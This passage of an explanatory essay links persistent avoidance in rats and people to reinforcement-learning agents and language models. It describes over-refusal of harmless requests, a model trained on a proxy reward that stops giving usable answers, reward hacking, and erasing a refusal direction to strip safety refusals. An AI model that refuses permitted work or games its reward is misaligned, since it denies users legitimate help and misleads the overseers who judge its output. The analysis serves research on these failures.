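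### When avoidance is costly

An animal loses almost nothing by jumping a low barrier, but a person who avoids coffee shops gives up something they might have enjoyed. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, used a more realistic task, in which avoiding a shock meant giving up access to food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for food. When a tone sounded, they could avoid a coming shock to the feet by stepping onto a platform, but they could not reach the lever from there. Each avoiding rat was paired with a rat that had no platform and received shocks on exactly the same trials, so both groups had the same experience of the tone and the shock.

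López-Moraga and colleagues ran three experiments with about a dozen rats in each group. In one, they removed the platform when they stopped the shocks, and expected rats that had been able to control the shock to lose their fear faster. In the others the platform stayed, and at least in the first of these they expected it to interfere with learning, as the button did for Lovibond's volunteers. The results didn't clearly support either expectation. The avoiding rats lost their fear of the tone about as quickly as their partners, whether or not they still had the platform. Those that still had it used it significantly less after a single session without shocks.

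One possible explanation, from López-Moraga and colleagues, is that avoidance that requires giving something up fades easily once the danger has gone, and then does not keep the fear from fading. They cite experiments in which people also avoided less and unlearned more readily when avoidance meant a clear sacrifice. Another difference is that stepping onto the platform did not turn off the tone, whereas in many earlier tasks the response ended the signal. The groups were small, so the results do not rule out a modest difference between them. All the rats were male, and another study with the same kind of task found avoidance harder to extinguish in females.

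The robot also loses something by taking the detour, but this does not push it back to the corridor, because a loss can discourage avoidance only if the learner detects it. A rat on the platform has recently eaten by pressing the lever and can learn that the food is still there, but the robot's estimates rank the detour higher, so it has no sign that it is losing anything.

The short training may matter even more than what the rats gave up by avoiding. López-Moraga and colleagues trained their rats to avoid for only two days. Other researchers who used a platform trained theirs for ten, and about a quarter of those rats kept avoiding after extinction. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compares rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. After training, the experimenters blocked the way to the platform with a clear barrier and played the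 tone without shocks for four days. Both groups froze equally at the start, but the rats trained for 20 days were still freezing more at the end, and their avoidance persisted. The policy-gradient robot also becomes harder to correct with longer training, though the cause may be different in rats.

Some rats keep retreating to a platform when they hear a tone that once signaled shocks, even after they have stopped fearing the tone. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* describes an experiment designed to separate the avoidance from the fear. The researchers removed the platform and played the tone without shocks until it hardly interrupted each rat's pressing for food, which took three to five daily sessions. They then put the platform back. If the rats had been avoiding the tone only because they had not learned it was safe, they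 should now have avoided it much less, but some still returned to the platform. A learned response can apparently outlast the fear that produced it. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in their game-playing agent, whose actions did not follow the errors in its own value estimates.

### Ugh fields, trapped priors and managed feelings

*Ugh fields* (2010), a post by a user called Roko on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in everyday life, in which people come to flinch from even thinking about a problem. Someone who has had trouble over an unpaid bill may at first feel bad only when the trouble arrives. Later they feel bad when they plan to deal with the bill, and eventually as soon as it crosses their mind, so they think about something else.

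Roko suggests that the brain may use temporal-difference learning, in which case the flinch moves backwards just as the shock's value moves from State 5 to State 1. Here, though, the avoided state is a thought, so a person may not notice the avoidance as they usually would if they had stopped going to coffee shops. An ignored bill also gets worse, whereas the repaired corridor stays as safe as it was. The post offers an observation and a suggested mechanism but no experiment, and it would be easy to stretch the term to cover any task a person dislikes.

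In *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality* (2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes people who encounter evidence but fail to learn from it. He starts from the idea that perception combines sensory information with what a person already expects. Someone who is terrified of dogs may meet a calm one and still be terrified, because their expectation outweighs what the dog does. They then remember the meeting as another one with a frightening dog. Alexander calls an expectation this resistant to evidence a *trapped prior*.

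Suppose someone rates dogs 9 out of 10 for danger, and a calm dog deserves a 1. If their perception is weighted 90% towards what they expect and 10% towards the actual dog, they experience the meeting as 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If their rating moves a fifth of the way towards each experience, it falls from 9 to 8.84 after this meeting. Without the distortion, it would have fallen to 7.4. Learning is ten times slower in this example, but the fear still falls at every meeting.

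So distortion of this kind slows changes in a fear but doesn't prevent them. The fear would be unable to change only if the person gave the dog's behaviour no weight, or counted their own terror as something bad that the dog had done. The second case resembles the near-miss idea of Moutoussis and colleagues. Alexander's account also suggests why therapists tend to begin gently, for example with a photograph of a dog or a dog at the far end of a park. These arouse less fear, so the person has a better chance of perceiving the dog as it is.

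Any single visit to the corridor would correct the robot's persistent avoidance. A person with a trapped prior, however, may already have had hundreds of encounters with what they fear, and another of the same kind would help little.

In an essay on Goodhart's law within the mind, the writer Kaj Sotala considers people who manage a feeling that no longer tracks what it used to. A feeling of safety, for instance, is useful because it usually goes with being safe. But a person can also learn to produce the feeling directly, by carrying pills on an already safe flight or checking a locked door for the tenth time, without becoming any safer. This pattern is closer to reward hacking than to persistent avoidance, because the person succeeds in producing the feeling, which is only a proxy for safety. Extra evidence about the lock may not help much, because the person is no longer checking to find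 out whether the door is locked.

### How far the comparison with artificial agents goes

The comparison between animals, people and robots is strongest where it concerns missing evidence. An animal in a box, a volunteer with a button and a robot at a fork all choose what they experience, so each can keep a false expectation by avoiding the situation that would correct it. This does not require any feature unique to living things, which is why a few lines of arithmetic reproduce much of the rodents' behavior. All three can also learn that the expectation is false if someone prevents them from avoiding the situation.

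But some avoidance is inborn. According to Lloyd and Dayan, inborn defences are especially valuable under mortal threat, because exploring to find the best response is usually too dangerous. Mice and deer keep away from the active components of predators' urine even if they have never met the predator. The psychologist Robert Bolles also argued that a frightened animal is limited at first to a few defences typical of its species, such as fleeing, freezing or fighting. Rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running, which is how they would escape from a predator, but they are much slower to learn to avoid it by rearing up.

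People may inherit some of this too. Krypotos and colleagues showed volunteers two shapes, one of which always came with a shock, then detached the electrodes and asked them to make symbolic movements towards or away from each shape. Moving away no longer achieved anything, and the volunteers had never been reinforced for avoiding the shape that came with the shock. They were still quicker to avoid that shape and approach the other than to do the reverse. The simple robot has no such tendency and will turn back as soon as the corridor has the higher estimate.

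People can also acquire or lose a fear without direct experience. For example, they can learn to fear dogs by watching someone who is afraid of them or by hearing that dogs attack people. In one experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe, volunteers first learned to sort arbitrary symbols into two groups. After receiving a shock with one symbol, they also avoided other symbols in its group, which had never come with a shock.

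Susie's treatment used the same ability in the other direction. She stood out of sight outside a coffee shop for an hour and recorded what the customers were wearing. Most of them were casually dressed and came to no harm, and by her own account this alone gave her the courage to start going in. She learned about the feared state without entering it, whereas the simple robot's estimate would not change even if it watched porters walk down the dry corridor all day.

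That robot also has nothing like fear, so it doesn't resist when a technician sends it down the corridor, and it has no alarm to mistake for evidence of danger. A patient in exposure therapy has to tolerate real distress, and some cannot. López-Moraga and colleagues cite a study of 2,606 patients in which three in ten completed fewer than eight sessions, usually regarded as the minimum useful course. Clinicians attributed 45 per cent of the dropouts to distress or avoidance.

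Fear can also come back after an animal seems to have lost it. In one of their experiments, López-Moraga and colleagues played the tone again a week after the last extinction session. The rats froze more than they had in that session, whether or not they had once been able to avoid the shock. The robot differs because raising its estimate for the corridor from −12 to 8 overwrites the old value, so the passage of time alone cannot restore it.

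## Experiments that remove the penalty from artificial agents

The corridor robot stores one number for each route, so it is easy to calculate what it will do after the designers delete the penalty. Most practical agents use neural networks. Nobody can predict their behaviour this way, so researchers have to remove the penalty and observe what the agents do.

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) used small simulated agents to model psychiatric disorders, training each with one of seven distortions, then removing the distortion and continuing the training. Some of the unwanted behaviour stopped completely, but most of the avoidance stayed.

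### Seven distortions and their removal

Each agent moves through a grid world, where it sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or step forward. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Its critic, the part that estimates the return, also receives six numbers that describe the agent's situation. One of these, *coping potential*, is the share of threats outside the agent's view. It is 1 when the agent sees no threats and close to 0 when it sees all of them.

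Two of the distortions produce avoidance. In the first, which Prasad calls anxiety, the agent loses w × (1 − coping potential) at every step, with w between 0.01 and 0.3. The agent's world has two goals at equal distance. The better goal is behind a corridor lined with deadly lava, and the other is in the open but worth 0.15 times as much. If the better goal is worth 1 and w is 0.3, the penalty for four steps with all the lava in view is about 1.2, which is more than the goal is worth.

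The second, which Prasad calls PTSD, is closer to the wet corridor. A tile on the short route to the goal shocks the agent, and a long detour is safe. Prasad describes all the disorder names as computational analogies, not clinical equivalents.

The other five distortions work as follows:

- Mania reverses the anxiety penalty, so the agent loses reward when threats are out of view.
- Checking pays a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, which halves with each return.
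- Addiction pays a bonus whenever the agent is on a "drug" tile.
- Depression charges the agent for every step forward.
- Impulsivity lowers the discount factor, so that later rewards count for less.

The anxiety penalty worked as intended. Ordinary PPO agents chose the better, riskier goal 73 per cent of the time. As Prasad raised the penalty through four levels, this fell to 43, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. When a penalty of the same size and frequency no longer coincided with the sight of lava, agents avoided the risky route at most 20 per cent of the time. The avoidance therefore depended on the link between penalty and threat rather than on losing reward in general.

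For the removal test, Prasad trained the most severely affected agents further, either with the distortion still in place or without it. Each condition had five runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

| Distortion | Measure | Distortion kept | Distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Checking | rate of returning to the checkpoint | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Addiction | share of time on the drug tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
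| Depression | share of actions that are steps forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| PTSD | use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Impulsivity | choice of the later, larger reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Prasad explains the difference by saying that mania, checking and addiction depend on a reward that is still distorted, whereas the other agents have formed habits that sustain themselves. The results also fit a simpler rule, that a behaviour stops if it takes the agent to where the reward has changed. An agent that sits on the drug tile finds out immediately that the tile now gives no reward, but one that avoids the lava corridor keeps collecting the lesser goal and learns nothing about the corridor. The corridor robot likewise corrected an optimistic estimate after one trip but kept a pessimistic one.

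Unlike the corridor robot, these agents kept exploring. PPO chooses actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and Prasad's training included a bonus for keeping the policy varied. But an agent needs several unlikely moves in a row to reach the goal behind the lava, and one wrong step kills it. Some of its accidental visits may therefore have reinforced the aversion.

### Why a bonus failed and a fading penalty worked

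Prasad first tried to cure the agents by rewarding them for reaching the route they avoided. This failed because they never went there and so never received the reward. Prasad then penalised the safe route instead and reduced that penalty to zero over the course of training, a method similar to response prevention in therapy. Afterwards, in the original world, the anxiety agents chose the risky goal 93 per cent of the time and the PTSD agents took the short route 90 per cent of the time.

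The corridor robot shows why the two methods differ. If its designers add a bonus of 50 for using the dry corridor, a trip through it becomes worth 58. The robot's estimate is still −12, so it takes the detour and never receives the bonus. If they instead deduct 20 from the detour, the robot learns of the change because it takes the detour and receives −15 each time. With a step size of 0.2, its estimate for the detour falls from 5 to about −12.3 after nine trips. That is below −12, so the robot tries the corridor, receives 8 and soon prefers it.

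However, the treatment replaces the robot's persistent avoidance of the corridor with persistent avoidance of the detour. The robot no longer takes the detour, so its estimate for the detour stays at −12.3 even after the designers remove the second penalty and the detour is worth 5 again. This does no harm while the corridor is dry. But if the leak returns and the designers restore the original deduction, the robot's estimate for the corridor will sink towards −12 and never fall below −12.3, so the robot will keep driving through the water.

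Prasad's treated agents may have acquired a similar aversion to the safe route. They chose the risky goal more often than agents that had never faced a penalty, which chose it 73 per cent of the time with ordinary PPO and 53 per cent with Prasad's own design. Prasad interprets the treatment's lasting effect as genuine relearning, but a new aversion would also outlast the penalty that caused it.

A more favourable explanation is that the treatment may have brought the anxiety agents closer to the best policy than ordinary training does. The risky goal is worth nearly seven times as much as the other at the same distance, so an agent that can get past the lava should always choose it. Agents that Prasad trained with a novelty bonus and no penalty of any kind did choose it every time. Prasad tested the treated agents in the original world, where both explanations predict the same choice. A test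 could separate the explanations by making the safe goal the better one after treatment and checking whether the agents switch.

### How strong the removal result is

Five runs is a small number. The anxiety and PTSD results after removal were both 0.20, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.39. The usual formula gives exactly these figures if one run recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all. Similarly, the results after treatment match 14 recoveries in 15 runs for anxiety and 9 in 10 for PTSD.

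If that reading is right, the treatment almost certainly did better than removal alone. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 experiments for anxiety and one in 60 for PTSD. The persistence is less certain, because four failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

Agents of Prasad's design that had never had a penalty chose the risky goal only 53 per cent of the time. If removing the penalty had fully restored the anxious agents to that condition, so that each run had a 53 per cent chance of ending on the risky route, at most one run in five would still end there about 15 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the old penalty, and not the difficulty of the task, kept those four runs on the safe route.

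The impulsive agents complicate Prasad's account because they had nothing to avoid. They could take a reward of 0.5 about three steps away or a reward of 1 about nine steps away. The two are equally attractive at a discount factor γ of about 0.89, where 0.5γ³ = γ⁹. At the most severe setting, γ = 0.6, the near reward was worth about ten times as much as the far one. Restoring γ to 0.99 made the far reward worth nearly twice as much as the near one, but the agents never chose it.

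A choice can therefore persist without a penalty. An agent that has stopped sampling the better option can keep choosing the worse one, whatever once made the worse one look better. This supports the explanation that choices persist because the agent lacks evidence about the alternative, but it counts against treating avoidance as a special category. The task may also have been difficult in itself, since ordinary agents took the near reward 46 per cent of the time.

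Prasad also tried three of the distortions in a three-dimensional world, with a standard agent that learned from images. The depression and addiction effects appeared again, but the anxiety penalty had no effect. Agents without the penalty already took the safe route every time, so any added avoidance could not have shown up in this world. It is therefore still unknown whether avoidance would outlast its penalty in a richer setting.

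### A planner that detours around a memory

An agent with a complete map could compare every route without taking any of them, but it can still take a needless detour if its planner adds a remembered penalty to part of the map. So missing evidence, a problem for agents that learn from their own trips, is not the only cause of needless detours.

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a hungry agent in a simulated world of ten squares by ten. The agent plans its way to food with A*, a standard algorithm that finds the route across a map with the lowest total weight. It can see all the food and obstacles but can't tell which food is poisonous. When it eats something bad, it stores an unpleasant memory that raises the weight of the squares concerned. The eaten food disappears and new food appears at a random place, so the memory can mark a danger that is no longer there.

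Howard reports two detours. In one, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. In the other, it went to food 5 moves away although other food was only 4 moves away. The remembered costs made up 41 per cent of the total cost of the first route and 36 per cent of the second.

Howard's log records how much unpleasant memory lay on each route, which allows a rough check of whether the memories caused these choices. If the weight added to a route is proportional to that amount, the second detour makes sense, with a total of 7.8 against 8.0 for the nearer food. But in the first case the direct route comes to about 19.4 and the detour to 20.2, so the agent should have gone straight there. Either the planner weighs memories in a more complicated way or something else contributed to the choice.

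Howard's agent has an accurate map of the obstacles but the wrong penalties for some squares. The Dyna-Q planner, by contrast, never found the new gap in its maze because its model still had a wall there. More planning would not help Howard's agent, since each new plan would use the same penalties. New evidence would help only if the program had a rule for lowering a remembered penalty in response.

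The example is limited evidence. Howard wrote the remembered penalty into the planner, so the detours it can produce are unsurprising, and two moments from a simulation cannot show how long the avoidance lasts. The agent also still cannot see whether food is poisonous. Even so, the example shows that an agent can keep an aversion after it is given a full view of its surroundings.

### Networks that forget a danger and return to it

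Neural networks can also fail in the opposite way. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent may learn to avoid a real danger, forget the danger because it has been avoiding it, and then return to it. Lipton and colleagues first described the problem in 2016, using deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table.

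In a neural network, unlike a table, training on one state can change the value estimate for another. An agent that avoids a danger adds no new examples of it to its training data. The old examples become a tiny share of the data or drop out, and then nothing keeps the estimate for the dangerous state low.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves about 0.01 up or down, with some random variation, and receives a reward equal to its position. The game ends if the player falls off either end. The best policy is to climb most of the way and turn back before the edge.

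The network soon learned to do this, but with more training it switched to always climbing, and the player fell. This happened partly because the reward rises with the player's position, through values such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, as long as the player stays away from the edge. A network that has lost its examples of falling will extend that trend and predict even more reward at the top. The researchers saw a similar relapse in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They compare the problem to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them.

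The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network to the agent. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer. The danger buffer keeps its examples however long the agent then avoids catastrophes. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from each buffer to predict F, the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. The program then subtracts λF from the agent's training reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

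In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, fear that began only five moves before the pole fell came too late for the agent to recover, so the researchers extended it to 20 moves. In three Atari video games, the agents scored more in all three and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. Simply training more often on stored catastrophes did not help in the toy tasks, which suggests that the warning zone around a catastrophe was important.

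Lipton and colleagues also prove that this extra penalty lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. But once a dangerous place becomes safe and useful, the best policy may spend much of its time there, which would make ε larger and allow a much greater loss.

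Intrinsic fear would make the corridor robot very hard to correct. Suppose all the examples in its danger buffer come from the wet corridor. After the repair, dry examples could reach the safe buffer only if the robot entered the corridor, which is already unlikely. Even if dry-corridor examples filled a tenth of the safe buffer, the fear network would learn a danger of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, because half of its training examples still come from the danger buffer. If they filled the whole safe buffer, the learned danger would still be 0.5. With λ = 20, the fear penalty would then subtract 10 from the corridor's reward of 8, and the robot would keep taking the detour.

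Forgetting, by contrast, could end the robot's avoidance of the corridor after the repair, and the robot would then find the floor dry. But forgetting does not depend on the repair, so the robot might also return while the floor is still wet.

### Newer ways of giving agents fear

Researchers have continued to build fear-like signals, mostly to keep agents away from danger during training. These studies do not test what happens when the danger ends, but their designs affect how easily an agent could discover that the danger is gone.

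*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) addresses agents' tendency to underestimate danger. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will see an 8 three times out of four, so it expects an average cost of 9. The paper's method adds a cost to states that resemble recently encountered unsafe states. In simulations, this greatly reduced safety violations while keeping performance comparable.

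Two features of this method should let an aversion fade. The memory holds only unsafe states that the agent's previous policy visited, so older ones drop out. The program also reduces the added cost when the agent seems to be overestimating danger. However, it bases this adjustment on the costs the agent incurs under its current policy, so it cannot directly detect an overestimate for a place the agent never goes.

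Other researchers have made bad experiences count for more. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated agents with eight real mice in a maze, where a robot predator chased the mice and hit them with puffs of air. The mice avoided the predator after one puff and kept avoiding it, while the agents usually needed several. The agents also took short, direct routes that brought them close to the predator. To make the agents more cautious, Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their stored experience by 200. They also added a penalty for states in which the estimated values of different actions varied widely, because this variation rose sharply when the predator appeared.

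The changes made the agents behave more like the mice. The overlap between the areas that agents and mice visited rose from 21 to 86 per cent, and the average run lengthened from 7 steps to 14, the same as the mice's average. The researchers measured this caution while the predator was still active.

Multiplying stored penalties could make an outdated one much harder to unlearn. Suppose the corridor robot trains on 100 stored corridor trips, of which 99 were dry and earned 8 each. If the remaining trip was wet and its reward of −12 is multiplied by 200, the average reward is about −16, so that one old trip would be enough to keep the robot out. Without the multiplication, the robot would start to prefer the corridor once 85 of the 100 trips were dry.

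Fear can also make an agent seek out what it is supposed to avoid. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the run but brought no penalty. They gave each agent a fear signal based on 38 examples of approaching the road and 38 of harmless movement, so that it could learn the danger without experiencing it.

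An earlier version of the fear signal, which responded to single images, never switched off completely. It subtracted about half a point per step on average, so an agent would have lost about 73 points over a full run of 150 steps, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. The quickest way to stop losing points was to end the run by stepping into the road. The average run fell from 115 steps without the signal to 61 with it.

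The newer signal applied only when the agent's last few views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough to pass a threshold. Sanchez and colleagues report that a low threshold, which triggers fear at a slight resemblance, made the agents extremely cautious, and they compare this to generalised anxiety. The evidence for a simple relationship between threshold and caution is weak, because the runs were longest at the middle threshold (135 steps, against 129 at the low one and 108 at the high one). None of the agents learned the task well. Their average reward for reaching the goal stayed at or below 0.001, compared with about 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

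Work on agents that keep learning as their tasks change usually treats forgetting as the main problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) defines forgetting as losing performance on earlier tasks after learning new ones, and points out that an agent that must never break a safety rule must also never forget safety-critical behaviour. This standard makes sense if the old danger may return. But it could also count the loss of an outdated aversion as a failure, because a robot that has learned to use the dry corridor would do worse if tested on the wet floor again.

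Preserving what an agent has learned is also not enough to keep it safe, because this can preserve an aversion only if training has already produced one. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a test of *elastic weight consolidation*, a method that discourages changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Combined with PPO, it reduced forgetting, but the agent still violated the safety limits heavily. Adding a penalty for violations brought safety to about the level of an established method designed for such limits, with less forgetting.

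### What makes an aversion last or fade

Although both experiments used neural networks, most of Prasad's agents kept an aversion that served no purpose, while Lipton's lost one they still needed. This may be partly because the agents spent their time in different places. The reward in Lipton's hill game drew the player up towards the edge, so training kept raising the estimates for positions right beside the danger. Prasad's anxious agents went to the other goal and stayed much further from the lava than ordinary agents did, and each successful trip strengthened their choice of the safe route. However, Prasad's further training lasted for a fixed period, and some of those agents might have gradually lost the aversion if it had continued.

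Stored penalties slow relearning about a place that has become safe, but they also keep a network from forgetting a place that is still dangerous. An aversion can last without old data, however. PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so Prasad's agents had no record of the old penalties once those had ended. The aversion survived in the policy, which then determined what new experience the agents collected.

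How widely an agent generalises affects both how far an aversion spreads and how it can end. In the method of Gao and colleagues, a state identical to a stored danger has a resemblance of 1, but a state at a distance of 0.1 on the method's scale has a resemblance of only 0.09. An aversion this narrow doesn't keep the agent out of neighbouring places, but good experiences there will do little to correct it. When corridors A and B shared a weight, by contrast, the aversion to A spread to B, but good trips through B also weakened the aversion.

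## Avoidance and persistent habits in language models

A language model acts by producing text, so it can avoid kinds of answer, such as help with a request that looks dangerous, a definite yes or no, or a shortcut that its grader penalises. Developers train these models with relatives of the policy-gradient methods that kept the robot on the detour, and much of the same arithmetic applies. There is less direct evidence for language models, because Prasad removed a penalty and kept training, whereas the main experiments on language models test related questions, such as whether a habit survives later training of a different kind.

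### Refusing requests that only look harmful

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. The model has to recognise these requests from their wording, which is an imperfect guide. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a request is harmful by adding up weights for the request's features. Its training data include "How do I kill my neighbour?", which mentions killing and has a human target. If these two features always occur together in the data, the model cannot learn which one matters, and training may give each a weight of 0.5. The model then estimates a 0.5 chance of harm for "How do I kill a Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program.

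Whether the model refuses depends on that estimate and on the penalties. If the penalty is 9 for a harmful answer and 1 for a needless refusal, refusing has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent, so the model refuses the programmer. Raising the first penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1 per cent, and the model starts to refuse requests that look even less like dangerous ones.

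Wang and colleagues argue that training picks up surface features because a reward reduces many considerations to one number, and the traits that survive are the ones an evaluator can easily detect. They mostly discuss traits that models overproduce, such as length and deference, but a penalty for harmful answers also reduces many considerations to one number.

A model that already refuses nearly all such questions may get little chance to learn better. In a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares their rewards. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use groups of eight and give the formula for an answer's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

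advantage = (reward for the answer − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the developers stop penalising answers to the Python question and instead give a reward of 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. If the model refuses 99 per cent of the time, all eight attempts are refusals in 92 per cent of groups. The rewards in these groups are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model. At a refusal rate of 99.9 per cent, this happens in more than 99 per cent of groups. GRPO also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting version, which helps preserve the refusals if the model was already refusing when this round of training began.

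When one attempt in eight answers, its advantage is about 2.6, which is a strong push. A reward of 50 would give the same advantage, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Prasad's bonus for entering the avoided route failed because the agents never collected it. Under GRPO, a larger bonus would not push the model harder even if the model did collect it.

Developers can get round this by training the model on answers that somebody else has written, which makes those answers more probable even if the model would rarely have produced them itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with *FalseReject*, which pairs 16,000 harmless but toxic-looking requests with suitable answers. They found that needless refusal was still a problem among 29 leading models, and that training on their examples reduced it substantially without making models less safe overall.

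The weights a model learns depend on the mixture of training examples. In the two-feature model, training only on harmless questions about killing processes would bring the weight for "kill" down to 0 and leave the question about the neighbour with a score of 0.5, which is still above the threshold but by a smaller margin. If the developers include both kinds of question, the weights can settle at 0 for "kill" and 1 for a human target, which gives the right result for both.

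A less selective method is to change the model's internal activity directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) erased one pattern of activity in 13 open models, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the pattern made them refuse harmless ones. Erasing it would therefore end useful refusals along with outdated ones.

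Some refusals come from outside the model. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block certain dangerous exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these raised refusals on the company's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. If Anthropic switched off such a classifier, the requests it blocks would reach the model immediately. But a refusal the model has learned stays in its weights after the developers change the reward, and they have to train it out.

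### Answers that never commit

A model can also avoid answering by writing at length. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Its instructions were to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the proxy reward counted only citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or even whether it answered at all.

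After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2 per cent. The whole loss came from a fall in the share of responses with a usable answer, from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Among usable answers, accuracy rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but the later figure rests on about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model's legal ability survived. On a smaller test set, accuracy among usable answers fell from 54.2 to 20 per cent, with one of five correct after training.

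Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that not answering is the best response to this reward. They assume the model can write equally long and jargon-filled text whether or not it adds an answer line. Under this assumption, a policy that never commits to an answer earns at least as much proxy reward as any policy whose text has the same average features. It earns strictly more than a policy that sometimes gives a short, direct answer.

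The proof supports a weaker conclusion. Under its assumption, a long essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns exactly as much as the same essay without that line, so a long essay that gives an answer is also optimal. The proxy discourages short texts, but this alone does not explain why the model stopped adding an answer to its long ones.

A length limit probably explains much of the model's failure to commit to an answer. The program stopped each response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The limit would often have cut off an answer at the end of a long response. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish a learned preference for not committing from answers that were cut off. They also tested only one model with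 one random seed.

The effect of dropping the proxy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If the limit cut the answers off, raising it might bring many of them back without retraining. If the model has learned to leave answers out, the developers would have to reward it for giving them, which can work only on tasks where it still gives some answers. In eight of the 16 tasks, none of the 20 test responses contained a usable answer.

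Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the proxy, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. A reward for correctness would therefore have to exceed about 2 for a bare correct answer to outscore a typical long response. Cutting two words from a long response to make room for an answer line lowers its score by only about 0.01, so even with a small reward for answering, an essay that ends with an answer would score higher than one that doesn't.

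How much worse the model became also depends on how the scoring treats silence.

| Legal model, share of 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No usable answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Right minus wrong | 10.0% | 3.5% |

Accuracy fell by nearly 43 percentage points, but the score from subtracting wrong answers from right ones fell by only 6.5. This second score was already low before training because the model gave many answers and they were right only slightly more than half the time.

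Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models have the opposite fault and reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to train and choose models therefore favour the ones that guess.

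One proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 per cent when c is 1 and 75 per cent when c is 3.

Stating the rule in each question would also help if the developers later cut the penalty from 3 to 0. A model that has only learned to abstain when it is less than 75 per cent sure will still abstain at 60 per cent, although an answer would now earn 0.6 on average. If the model has instead learned to follow the stated rule, it can change its threshold with the next question.

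Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. The differences suggest that a capable model need not guess often, but they do not show which part of each company's training caused them.

A low guessing rate does not prove good judgment either. Calculated the same way, the legal model's rate was 80 per cent before training, since it gave wrong answers to 40 of every 50 questions that it failed to get right. After training, the rate was 4 per cent. By this measure alone, a model that had almost stopped answering would look greatly improved.

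### Habits that survive later training

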